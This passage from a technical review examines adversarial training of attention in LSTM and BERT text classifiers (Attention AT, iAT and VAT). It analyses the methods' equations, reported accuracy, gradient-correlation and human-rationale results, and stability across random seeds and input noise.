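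Kitada and Iyatomi claim that this construction leads to "attention difference enhancement". If all the scores in a sentence are nearly equal, rescaling each list of differences to length 1 turns tiny differences into large ones. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the method therefore finds more effective disturbances within the same limit, and that these disturbances increase the differences in attention between words. They expect the rescaling to have practically no effect when the scores already differ clearly.

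Their equations do not support this claim. They add the gradient with respect to the coefficients directly to the scores, which cannot be quite right, because there are $T^2$ coefficients and only $T$ scores. The natural reading is that the coefficients first go through the formula for $r_t(\alpha)$, as in Sato and colleagues' method. On that reading, Attention iAT gives exactly the same disturbance as Attention AT.

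To see why, let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of word $t$, as in Attention AT, and keep the difference lists fixed. A coefficient can affect the loss only through the score of its own word, so starting from coefficients of zero,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \alpha_{t,k}} = g_t\,\tilde d_{t,k}$$

Each list $\tilde d_t$ has length 1, so the length of this whole gradient is

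$$\sqrt{\sum_t g_t^2 \sum_k \tilde d_{t,k}^{\,2}} = \sqrt{\sum_t g_t^2} = \|g\|_2$$

and the coefficients are $\alpha_{t,k} = \epsilon\, g_t\, \tilde d_{t,k} / \|g\|_2$. Putting them into the formula for the disturbance gives

$$r_t = \frac{\epsilon\, g_t}{\|g\|_2} \sum_k \tilde d_{t,k}^{\,2} = \frac{\epsilon\, g_t}{\|g\|_2}$$

which is the disturbance in Attention AT. This is a deduction from the published equations and not a result that Kitada and Iyatomi report.

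The three-word example confirms this. The difference list of the first word is (0, 0, −1), and that of the third is (0.71, 0.71, 0) after rescaling. With $\epsilon = 1$, the coefficients are (0, 0, −0.41) for the first word and (−0.58, −0.58, 0) for the third. Multiplying each difference by its coefficient and adding the products gives 0.41 for the first word and −0.82 for the third, as before.

The two methods would still agree if someone solved the worst-case problem exactly. Attention iAT can produce any disturbance $r$ within the limit by using the coefficients $\alpha_{t,k} = r_t\,\tilde d_{t,k}$, which have the same length as $r$. Coefficients within the limit also cannot produce a disturbance longer than the limit. The same reasoning applies to Attention iVAT, whose random start also has no preferred direction. The only exception is a text whose scores are all equal, because its difference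 lists are zero and cannot be rescaled.

The rescaling cancels the enhancement that Kitada and Iyatomi credit it with. Without the rescaling, the disturbance of each word would be proportional to $g_t \|d_t\|_2^2$, and words whose scores lie far from the others would get a larger share. This would emphasise existing differences, but it would be a different method from Attention AT.

The disturbance also does not necessarily increase the differences in attention, since its direction depends on the loss. In the example, it moves the scores from (0, 0, 1) to (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), which narrows the gap and reverses the order. Training may respond by widening the gap, but it may do so under Attention AT too. The sample heat maps in Kitada and Iyatomi's paper do not suggest that Attention iAT sharpens attention more than Attention AT. Kitada and Iyatomi describe Attention AT as the method that concentrated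 most strongly on a few words.

### Why the restriction matters for embeddings

Sato and colleagues' restriction rules out most of the directions in which an embedding could move. Their embeddings for sentiment had 256 dimensions. For each word in a text, they found the ten words with the nearest embeddings and computed a direction of length 1 towards each. A disturbance may combine only those ten directions, so it stays within a subspace of at most ten dimensions. But an attention score is a single number that can only go up or down, and any difference list that isn't zero allows both.

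Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, the loss rises fastest along (0, 1), and the only neighbouring word lies in the direction (0.8, 0.6). A disturbance restricted to that direction raises the loss by only 0.6 times as much as an unrestricted one of equal length. The calculation that reduced Attention iAT to Attention AT does not work for embeddings, because the gradient and the allowed direction are now vectors that can point different ways.

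The coefficients are also meaningful for embeddings, where the largest one shows which substitution would do the most harm. In a positive review, the restricted disturbance pointed from "better" towards "worse", and in an ungrammatical sentence it pointed from "practise" towards the correct "play". The unrestricted disturbance of "practise" lay closest to the direction of the misspelt word "UNFORTUNETELY", which explains nothing. Sato and colleagues could also turn some disturbances into real attacks. In one scathing review, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

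Sato and colleagues had expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, but on IMDB the error was 6.08% with Word iAT and 6.12% with Word AT. Using Word iAT instead of Word AT lowered the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 15.84% to 14.24%, and raised it only on the DBpedia topics, from 0.92% to 0.99%. Moving each embedding towards a randomly chosen neighbour was much less effective, with an error of 6.69% on IMDB, so the improvement doesn't come just from moving towards real words. The two methods' limits are not directly comparable, because they used 15 for the coefficients in Word iAT and 5 for the disturbance itself in Word AT.

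The word "interpretable" therefore means different things in the two settings. In Word iAT, it describes the disturbance, which a person can interpret. Kitada and Iyatomi point out that this does not make the model's predictions easier to interpret, and they apply the word to the resulting attention weights instead. But a disturbance of attention scores already shows which words gain and lose attention, with or without difference lists.

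### What could make the variants differ in practice

Kitada and Iyatomi nevertheless found a higher correlation between attention and gradients with Attention iAT than with Attention AT on all ten of their datasets, and with Attention iVAT than with Attention VAT on all six. If the methods were identical and the datasets independent, the probability of Attention iAT scoring higher on all ten by chance would be less than one in a thousand. More likely, the implementation or the tuning differed in a way that the equations do not show.

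One candidate is the flow of gradients through the difference lists. These lists depend on the scores, and thus on the parameters, so a program might include that dependence when it updates the network. If the coefficients are constants at that point, however, this makes no difference. The extra term for word $t$ is

$$\sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\,\partial \tilde d_{t,k} = \frac{\epsilon\, g_t}{\|g\|_2} \sum_k \tilde d_{t,k}\,\partial \tilde d_{t,k} = \frac{\epsilon\, g_t}{2\|g\|_2}\,\partial \sum_k \tilde d_{t,k}^{\,2} = 0$$

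because the length of the list is always 1.

The starting value of the coefficients is a more plausible cause. The derivation starts from zero, but Kitada and Iyatomi describe the coefficients as trainable parameters, which programs usually initialize randomly. The program would then compute the gradient at scores that the random coefficients had already perturbed, so the gradient could point in a different direction.

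A program could also follow the printed equations more literally and skip the formula for $r_t(\alpha)$. It would then have to reduce each word's $T$ coefficients to one number, for instance by adding them. In the three-word example, this would give a disturbance of (−0.41, −0.41, −1.15), which lowers the probability only to 0.827 even though it is longer than the one in Attention AT. Such a method would depend on the score differences, but it would no longer train against the worst case.

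Finally, Kitada and Iyatomi tuned $\epsilon$ separately for each method, so even identical algorithms could have ended up with different disturbance sizes and random seeds. Their released code would show how the program computes the coefficients and applies them to the scores. Training both variants with the same $\epsilon$ and seeds would be a simple test. If the program follows the equations as read here, the two networks should be identical apart from rounding errors.

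## Do the trained weights agree better with gradients and with people?

The trained weights mostly do agree better with gradients. In the first of two studies by Kitada and Iyatomi, attention weights trained with Attention iAT correlated better with gradient importance than vanilla weights did on all ten datasets, by 0.11 on average. Their second study also found better agreement with people on film reviews, though agreement stayed low. It is harder to say how much of these gains comes from disturbing attention in particular, because random noise and extra training text account for a good part of the improvement in predictions.

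### Predictions with labelled data only

For their study of Attention AT and Attention iAT (the AT study), Kitada and Iyatomi took most of their datasets from Jain and Wallace: four of the seven for classification, all four for question answering, and SNLI. They added MultiNLI, which has the same format as SNLI but more varied text. They kept the two news datasets and left out the hospital records. This selection is awkward because Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that equal weights work almost as well as learned attention on the news datasets but clearly worse on the hospital records.

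Every network had the same one-layer bidirectional LSTM. Besides vanilla attention, the comparison included Word AT, Word iAT and a control that adds random noise to the attention scores. The table gives the F1 score for the four classification datasets and accuracy for the rest, in percent. (For SNLI and MultiNLI the reported measure is micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every example has exactly one label.)

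| Dataset | Vanilla | Word AT | Random noise in scores | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.27 | 79.61 | 81.90 | 81.72 | 82.20 |
| IMDB | 88.77 | 89.65 | 89.79 | 90.00 | 90.21 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.05 | 95.11 | 96.09 | 96.69 | 96.58 |
| AG News | 95.27 | 95.59 | 96.08 | 96.12 | 96.19 |
| CNN | 64.95 | 65.67 | 65.78 | 65.93 | 66.17 |
| bAbI, one fact | 99.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
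| bAbI, two facts | 45.10 | 79.50 | 80.60 | 82.30 | 85.40 |
| bAbI, three facts | 52.00 | 55.10 | 55.35 | 56.00 | 57.10 |
| SNLI | 78.64 | 79.03 | 79.23 | 79.19 | 79.32 |
| MultiNLI | 60.26 | 60.72 | 60.97 | 61.17 | 61.34 |

Attention iAT has the best score on nine of the ten datasets, counting a four-way tie at 100% on the easiest bAbI task. Attention AT is slightly ahead on 20 Newsgroups. Both methods beat Word AT on every dataset except the tied one. Kitada and Iyatomi take this as support for their hypothesis that attention matters more than the embeddings for finding the significant words.

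But random noise in the attention scores also beats Word AT on the same nine datasets. Excluding the easiest bAbI task, noise alone achieves 66% to 90% of Attention iAT's gain over vanilla attention, and it scores slightly higher than Attention AT on SST and SNLI. So disturbing the attention scores during training matters much more for accuracy than choosing the worst direction in which to disturb them.

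Most of the differences between the attention methods are too small to interpret. If F1 is treated roughly as accuracy, a score of $p$ on $n$ test texts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That is 0.9 points for SST (1,821 test sentences) and about 1 point for 20 Newsgroups (357 test posts). The difference between Attention AT and Attention iAT is smaller than one standard error on every dataset except the two-fact bAbI task. The gain over vanilla attention on 20 Newsgroups amounts to five or six posts. Some of this error cancels out in a comparison because the networks classify the same test texts, but the calculation leaves out the variation between random seeds.

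The largest gain by far, from 45.10% to 85.40% on the two-fact bAbI task, is also the least convincing. The vanilla network does worse there than on the three-fact task, which ought to be harder, and every other method, including random noise, reaches about 80%. Most likely, the vanilla network got stuck during training and almost any disturbance would have freed it. Training with a few more random seeds would settle this.

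Tuning may also have favoured the disturbed networks. Kitada and Iyatomi chose the disturbance size $\epsilon$ that scored best on validation texts and reported its test score. This is better practice than tuning on the test set, as Jain and Wallace had done. But vanilla attention has no $\epsilon$ to tune, so unless it got as many training runs, the other methods had more chances of a lucky run. The best of 100 runs that differ only by chance scores about 2.5 standard deviations above their average on the validation texts, and some of that advantage can carry over to the test texts. The comparison between random noise and Attention AT is fairer, because both have a disturbance size to tune.

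### Correlation with gradients

The results for Pearson's correlation between attention weights and gradient importance look different:

| Dataset | Vanilla | Word AT | Random noise in scores | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
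| AG News | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.891 |
| CNN | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.373 | 0.514 | 0.589 |
| SNLI | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| MultiNLI | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

The direction of the disturbance clearly matters here. Random noise improves predictions on all ten datasets but lowers the correlation between attention weights and gradients on eight, whereas Attention AT has a higher correlation than noise on nine. The noise control is the best part of the study's design because it rules out that any regularisation of attention would bring the weights closer to the gradients. It also shows that accuracy and correlation can move in opposite directions.

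The evidence that attention is the right place for the disturbance is much weaker. Attention AT and Word AT differ only in where they add the disturbance, and each has the higher correlation on five datasets. Attention AT's correlation is 0.024 higher on average, but the difference falls to 0.004 without SST.

Attention iAT beats both word-based methods on every dataset, though its lead over Word iAT is at most 0.023 on IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, CNN, SNLI and the easiest bAbI task. Its advantage therefore depends on how it differs from Attention AT. The two methods use the same disturbance in the published equations, yet their correlations differ by 0.04 on average.

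Random seeds probably don't explain that consistent gap of 0.04, because separate training runs can end up much closer than that. Word AT and Word iAT are different methods, yet their correlations differ by at most 0.004 on any dataset, and their scores by at most 0.3 points. Differences in the program or the tuning are more likely causes, so the best correlations in the study belong to a method whose workings are not fully documented.

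In the 2023 summary of his dissertation, Kitada says this work aims to make different interpretation methods give the same basis for a prediction. He argues that people lose trust in a system when the methods disagree. By that standard, Attention iAT succeeds on all ten datasets. But Pearson's $r$ can rise either because both explanations are right about the network or because training has concentrated both on the same few words. Kendall's τ would help to distinguish a better ranking from sharper weights, but the AT study reports only Pearson's $r$.

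### Adding unlabelled text

In their study of Attention VAT and Attention iVAT (the VAT study), Kitada and Iyatomi kept the recurrent network and six of the datasets: SST, IMDB, AG News, CNN, SNLI and MultiNLI. The VAT methods need unlabelled text. For the single-text tasks, Kitada and Iyatomi took it from the One Billion Word corpus, a large collection of English news sentences. For the tasks with two texts, they used half of the training set as unlabelled data, so the networks had only half the labels.

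SST is the clearest place to see what the additions contribute. The two AT rows below contain no extra text.

| Method on SST | Unlabelled text | F1 (%) | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | no | 79.27 | 0.652 or 0.852 |
| Word AT | no | 79.61 | 0.647 |
| Attention AT | no | 81.72 | 0.852 |
| Word VAT | yes | 83.04 | 0.779 |
| Attention iVAT | yes | 83.22 | 0.901 |

VAT on attention raises the score from 79.27 to 83.22, but Word VAT achieves all but 0.18 points of that gain, a difference of about three sentences out of 1,821. When training used only labelled data, moving the disturbance from the embeddings to the attention scores raised the F1 score by 2.1 points. Unlabelled text therefore seems to remove most of the reason to disturb attention, at least for accuracy on SST.

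Moving from Word AT to Word VAT raised the F1 score by 3.4 points. Word VAT both replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction and adds unlabelled text, so the two effects can't be separated from the table alone. But on a two-label task such as SST, AT and VAT perturb the network along the same line, so it is reasonable to attribute most of the gain to the unlabelled text. The comparison between Attention AT and Attention VAT also combines the two changes. Isolating the effect of the virtual method would require running it without the unlabelled text.

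Only the comparison between Word VAT and Attention VAT, which use the same data, isolates the effect of where the disturbance is applied. On SST, the correlation with gradients is 0.779 for Word VAT and 0.898 for Attention VAT. The extra text cannot explain this difference of 0.12, so it is better evidence for disturbing attention than anything in the AT study. Attention iVAT raises the correlation by only another 0.003, as expected if it is nearly the same method as Attention VAT.

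### Which vanilla value is right?

For vanilla attention on SST, the AT study reports a correlation of 0.652 and the VAT study reports 0.852. Both give the vanilla network an F1 score of exactly 79.27, which suggests that they describe the same trained network. If so, at most one of the correlations is right.

The lower vanilla value for SST, 0.652, is more believable. Word AT's 0.647 is close to it, and Word AT also has little effect on the other three single-text datasets, where it raises the correlation by 0.05 on IMDB and hardly changes it on the two news datasets. The higher value would mean that Word AT reduces the correlation on SST by 0.2, which is out of line with those results. The higher value is also the doubtful one from Kitada and Iyatomi's 2020 conference paper, and someone may have copied it from there.

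If the vanilla correlation is 0.652, Attention iVAT improves it by 0.25. If it is 0.852, Attention iVAT improves it by only 0.05, Attention AT does not improve it on SST, and Word VAT makes it worse. The comparison between Word VAT and Attention VAT holds either way because it does not involve the vanilla network.

The VAT study has a smaller discrepancy for AG News, where the correlation for Attention iVAT is 0.907 in one table and 0.917 in another. Both values are above the 0.891 that Attention iAT reached with labels alone, so the order of the methods does not change. But this unexplained difference of 0.01 is three times the gap between Attention VAT and Attention iVAT on SST, which is a reason not to rank those two.

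### How much unlabelled text, and which?

The MultiNLI results give a rough idea of how far unlabelled text can replace labels. In the VAT study, where about 157,000 of the 314,161 training pairs would have kept their labels, the correlation rises from 0.517 for vanilla attention to 0.647 for Attention iVAT. In the AT study, which uses all the labels, it rises from 0.541 to 0.668 for Attention iAT. The two gains, 0.130 and 0.127, are practically equal. With half the labels, Attention iVAT comes within about 0.02 of Attention iAT with all of them, and is well above a vanilla network trained on all the labels.

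This is a favourable case, though, because the unlabelled pairs come from the same dataset as the labelled ones, cover the same genres and were written in the same way. People who lack labels often lack such well-matched text too. The labelled training set is also large, at 157,000 pairs, so we can infer little from the result about training with a few hundred.

The single-text tasks are a more demanding test because their unlabelled text comes from news, which has little in common with film reviews. Kitada and Iyatomi also compared sources of unlabelled text, and they conclude that it doesn't need to be chosen carefully, since both predictions and interpretability can improve even when the source is unrelated to the task. That would be useful in practice because anyone can download news text, whereas unlabelled hospital records, for example, are hard to obtain.

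It also raises a doubt about what the network learns from the text. A sentiment classifier has to give a sentence about a parliamentary vote some probability of being a positive review, even though that probability is meaningless. Attention VAT then trains the network to keep the probability steady when the attention scores move. This can only make the network more resistant to disturbed attention, by evening out the evidence across positions or inflating the scores, and can't teach it which words express an opinion about a film. Matched text could teach it more, because film reviews contain the words whose importance is in question. If unrelated text works about as well, that suggests the benefit comes from general regularisation, much like the effect of random noise on accuracy in the AT study.

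### Agreement with people

The VAT study also compares attention with the words that people marked as evidence in film reviews. The reviews and the scores come from ERASER.

| Method on film reviews | Token F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla attention | 0.097 | 0.326 |
| Best attention after adversarial training | 0.128 | 0.417 |
| BERT pipeline trained on human rationales | 0.145 | 0.502 |

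The pipeline in the last row learned from examples of words people had marked. The attention networks learned only from the review labels, so their training did not directly reward highlighting the same words. Even so, adversarial training closes about half of the gap to the pipeline in area under the precision-recall curve and about two thirds of the gap in token F1.

The absolute values are still low. The human annotators averaged an F1 of 0.80, so nobody would mistake these heat maps for the work of a person. Even the pipeline reaches only 0.145, however, and that suggests something is odd about token F1 here. DeYoung and colleagues' precision-recall area of 0.259 for random scores implies that people marked roughly a quarter of the words. A heat map that simply highlighted every word would then have a token F1 of

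$$\frac{2 \cdot 0.259 \cdot 1}{0.259 + 1} \approx 0.41$$

which is three times the best value for attention. A method whose highlights are at least as precise as random ones can score as low as 0.128 only if it highlights less than about 9% of the words. Token F1 is therefore low mostly because the methods highlight too little, and a rise from 0.097 to 0.128 could mean better words or simply more of them.

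The precision-recall area has no such cut-off and is the better guide. If random scores give 0.259, vanilla attention is 0.067 above chance and the best trained attention, at 0.417, is 0.158 above it. That is a clear improvement, but DeYoung and colleagues also found a value of 0.417 for ordinary attention in a network that combines BERT with a recurrent encoder, so on this measure a stronger encoder improved agreement with people as much as adversarial training did.

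All this concerns plausibility. To judge faithfulness as well, one would want at least comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the same reviews.

### How solid are the numbers?

Neither study contains a significance test. The tables in both give a single value per method and dataset without error bars. One figure in the VAT study has error bars from five random seeds, but the results for the correlations and the human rationales have none.

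The consistency across datasets partly makes up for this. Attention iAT has a higher correlation than both vanilla attention and Attention AT on all ten datasets, which would rarely happen by chance if the datasets were independent. They are not quite independent, since three are bAbI tasks and two have the same sentence-pair format, but the direction of the effect is probably real. Its size on any single dataset is less certain. On 20 Newsgroups, the gain over vanilla attention is 0.006, which could easily vanish with a different seed.

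The networks are also weak by the standards of the time. The best F1 score on IMDB is 90.21, so the classifier gets roughly one review in ten wrong. Miyato and colleagues' error on the same film reviews was 7.39% before any adversarial training. Their network and data differed in several ways, but a method that helps a classifier with a 10% error may help a more accurate one less.

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, although other researchers have tested the methods with different measures. Kitada and Iyatomi released the code for the AT study, so others could repeat it, but the repository has only seven stars and one fork, which suggests that few people have tried. Kitada's dissertation summary restates the results of both studies and contains no new experiments on them.

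### Robust to what?

Both studies have "robust" in the title, but the robustness test in the AT study concerns the choice of $\epsilon$. Kitada and Iyatomi trained 100 times with random values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 30 and plotted the validation performance for SST, CNN and MultiNLI. Performance got worse as $\epsilon$ increased with Word AT and Word iAT, but stayed almost constant with Attention AT and Attention iAT. They report similar trends on the other datasets.

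This makes the attention methods easier to use, because a badly chosen $\epsilon$ does little harm. It is less informative as a comparison, because much of the range lies above the values that Sato and colleagues used for embeddings. Kitada and Iyatomi also acknowledge that the same $\epsilon$ means different things for scores and for embeddings.

The plots also show only how well the finished networks predict. They omit the correlation with gradients, so raising $\epsilon$ from 3 to 30 might leave accuracy unchanged but produce quite different heat maps. They don't show what happens when someone disturbs a trained network's attention, which is the vulnerability that motivated the method.

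Neither study measures attention stability, meaning how much the attention weights change with a new seed or a reworded input. The AT study evaluates predictions, correlation with gradients and the effect of $\epsilon$, and none of the four criteria in the VAT study covers stability. A network's attention weights could agree closely with its gradients on both "This film is just plain horrible" and the version with "movie" and "terrible", yet highlight different words in each.

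## Do the trained weights stay the same when the input or the seed changes?

Attention weights vary considerably between training runs, and there is little evidence that Attention AT makes them steadier. Hu and colleagues trained networks with Attention AT and Attention iAT to compare with their own method, SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention). When the input contained small amounts of noise, Attention AT gave much steadier predictions than ordinary training, but its attention weights changed more than those from ordinary training in nine of twelve settings. This is the main independent test of the methods, but several inconsistencies in its tables limit the conclusions they can support.

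### Variation between training runs

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (2019; not the Jain of Jain and Wallace) tested whether networks that differ only in their random seed produce similar explanations. They reused Jain and Wallace's code and most of their classification datasets, trained convolutional and recurrent classifiers from ten seeds each, and repeated part of the experiment with 100 seeds. In their opening example, two convolutional networks classify the same review correctly and with high confidence, but attend to completely different words.

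They compared the attention weights of pairs of networks using relative entropy, which is the KL divergence, and also compared the top 20% of words using the Jaccard distance:

$$J(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words that the two networks highlight. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important items differed between seeds. If these percentages are Jaccard distances, they somewhat overstate the disagreement, because each mismatch removes a word from the intersection and also adds one to the union. For example, two equally large sets that share two thirds of their words have a distance of 50%. For such equally large sets, distances of 40 to 60% would mean that 25 to 43% of the highlighted words differ, which is still a lot for an explanation.

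Attention varied most on the Diabetes records and least on SST, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had found. Length may explain part of the difference. A Diabetes record has 1,858 words on average, so its top 20% contains about 370 words, and most of these probably have weights so close to zero that their order is arbitrary. But words with such small weights have little effect on relative entropy, which was also high for these records.

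Madhyastha and Jain found similar variation in two other kinds of explanation, gradient importance and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a text. The networks themselves therefore seem to have learned to rely on different words, and stabilising only the attention layer would not change that. Madhyastha and Jain argue that the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same in any network that performs well. That is reasonable to want when the goal is to learn about the task, but equally accurate networks may use different clues.

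Their accuracy figures also help in judging the gains that Kitada and Iyatomi reported from single runs. Across ten seeds, the recurrent network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.11 points on SST, 1.34 on IMDB and 0.32 on AG News. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is $\sqrt 2$ times as large. Attention AT's gains over vanilla attention were 2.45, 1.23 and 0.85 points, or about 1.6, 0.6 and 1.9 standard deviations of such a difference, so none of the three would be convincing alone. This comparison is rough, since the data splits differed and it mixes F1 with accuracy.

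### Averaging parameters during training

Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation without any adversarial training. Their method, aggressive stochastic weight averaging (ASWA), averages the network's parameters, which are also called weights but have nothing to do with attention weights. After each batch of examples, it updates a running average $\bar W$ of the parameters $W$:

$$\bar W \leftarrow \bar W + \frac{W - \bar W}{n + 1}$$

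where $n$ is the number of values already in the average. At the end of each pass through the data, the average replaces the current parameters, and training continues from there. Earlier versions of weight averaging started only when training was about three quarters complete. ASWA is "aggressive" because it averages from the start and at every step.

A variant, norm-filtered ASWA (NASWA), updates the average $\bar W$ only when the parameters have moved unusually far. It keeps a list of the sizes of recent changes. If the latest change is larger than the mean of the list, NASWA includes the current parameters in $\bar W$ and starts a new list. Otherwise it adds the size of the change to the list. Madhyastha and Jain reasoned that large changes are a sign of diverging training paths, so averaging should be most useful when they occur.

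| Dataset | Deviation: ordinary | Deviation: ASWA | Deviation: NASWA | Mean: ordinary | Mean: ASWA | Mean: NASWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Diabetes | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| SST | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Anemia | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| AG News | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
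| Tweets on drug side effects | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.9 |

The entries are the standard deviation and the mean of the recurrent network's accuracy over ten seeds, in percent. ASWA reduced the standard deviation by an average of 72% in the convolutional networks and, by the same calculation, about 55% in the recurrent ones. Accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly, but it fell by about one percentage point on the tweets here, and from 87.4% to 85.9% on Diabetes in the convolutional network.

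The attention weights also became more consistent. In one of the convolutional experiments, both methods lowered the average relative entropy between seeds by about 60%. Part of this drop might have come from averaging in parameters from early training, which could flatten the attention without improving the explanation. Flattening can't be the whole reason, because the Jaccard distance also fell, and it depends only on which words are in the top 20%. Gradients and LIME became more consistent too, which suggests that averaging made the networks more alike and not just their heat maps.

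Weight averaging is therefore a strong alternative that takes little compute when the main concern is the seed. It would also combine easily with Attention AT, because it changes how training updates the parameters, while Attention AT changes the loss.

### Attention AT under small noise

Hu and colleagues tested stability against changes in the input. They used a plain recurrent network (RNN), a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, each followed by an attention layer like Kitada and Iyatomi's. The four datasets, each with two labels, contain film-review sentences (SST and Rotten Tomatoes), texts expressing one of two emotions (Emotion), and posts that may contain hate speech (Hate). For each text, they added Gaussian noise to the embedding of one word, then measured the change in the attention weights with JSD and the change in the prediction with TVD.

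The table shows the results for their smallest noise setting, 0.001. "Noise" is Kitada and Iyatomi's random-noise control. Lower is better throughout.

| Network and dataset | JSD: vanilla | JSD: noise | JSD: AT | JSD: iAT | TVD: vanilla | TVD: noise | TVD: AT | TVD: iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, Emotion | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.017 | 20.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| RNN, SST | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
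| RNN, Hate | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| RNN, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| LSTM, Emotion | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 23.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 18.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| LSTM, Hate | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 15.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| LSTM, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.076 | 20.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
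| BERT, Emotion | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 2.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BERT, SST | 0.005 | 0.086 | 0.005 | 0.129 | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| BERT, Hate | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 1.77 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.108 | 2.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Attention AT made predictions steadier in every setting, by a factor of between 4.5 and 18. Its attention weights, however, moved more than vanilla weights in nine settings, equally in one and less in two. Attention iAT had a higher JSD than vanilla attention in all twelve. On the Emotion dataset with the RNN, Attention AT lowered the TVD from 20.1 to 2.7 but raised the JSD from 0.002 to 0.055. (Since TVD cannot exceed 1, only the ratios between its values are informative here.)

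It is not surprising that predictions are steadier while attention is less steady. The loss in Attention AT rewards correct predictions under disturbed attention, but has no term for how far the weights move when a word changes. Inflated attention scores might also contribute to the less steady attention. If three words have scores of 1, 1 and 0, and noise changes them to 1.1, 0.9 and 0, the JSD between the weights is about 0.001. If the network doubles all its scores, it also doubles the effect of the noise, so 2, 2 and 0 change to 2.2, 1.8 and 0, and the JSD rises to about 0.005. Once a single word has nearly all the weight, larger scores make the JSD smaller instead.

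Choosing the worst direction again seems to matter little for the predictions. Training with random noise made predictions steadier than Attention AT did in eight of the twelve settings. Word AT beat Attention AT in ten, as one might expect, since the test disturbs embeddings and Word AT trains on disturbed embeddings. Both methods also made attention move more in most settings, noise in eleven and Word AT in ten. So the increased movement is a side effect of this whole family of methods, not just of Attention AT.

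Hu and colleagues did not reproduce the gains in accuracy either. On SST with an LSTM, Attention AT raised Kitada and Iyatomi's F1 score from 79.3 to 81.7, but lowered Hu and colleagues' from 80.9 to 77.9. Attention AT had a lower F1 score than vanilla attention in eight of the twelve settings. However, Hu and colleagues chose when to stop training by looking at the F1 score on the test set, so their scores are not independent test results. They also wrote their own versions of the competing methods, following the original papers and any official code, and do not give the size of the disturbance they used for Attention AT. They describe it as a disturbance of the attention *weights*. If they meant this literally, they tested a different method, since Kitada and Iyatomi disturb the attention scores before the softmax. Hu and colleagues also had less reason than Kitada and Iyatomi to tune Attention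 AT carefully, because it competed with their own method.

### Larger noise

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with noise settings of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05. Here are some of the JSD values at the two extremes:

| Network and dataset | Vanilla, 0.001 | Vanilla, 0.05 | Attention AT, 0.001 | Attention AT, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, Emotion | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| RNN, SST | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
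| LSTM, SST | 0.027 | 0.258 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| LSTM, Hate | 0.060 | 0.190 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| BERT, Emotion | 0.024 | 0.193 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| BERT, Hate | 0.036 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.035 |

At the largest noise level, Attention AT has a higher JSD than vanilla attention in seven settings and a lower one in five, while Attention iAT has a higher JSD in eight and a lower one in four. On SST with the LSTM, Attention AT's weights change far less than vanilla attention's (0.030 against 0.258). So the claim that adversarial training makes attention less stable holds for very small noise but not in general.

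Oddly, though, Attention AT's values hardly depend on the amount of noise. For small changes, JSD grows with the square of the change, so fifty times the noise should raise it about 2,500-fold if the noise setting is a standard deviation, or 50-fold if it is a variance, as Hu and colleagues' formula implies. JSD would grow more slowly near its maximum of 0.69, but 0.055 is far below that. The vanilla network's TVD also hardly depends on the noise. With the LSTM on Emotion, it is 23.4 at every noise setting.

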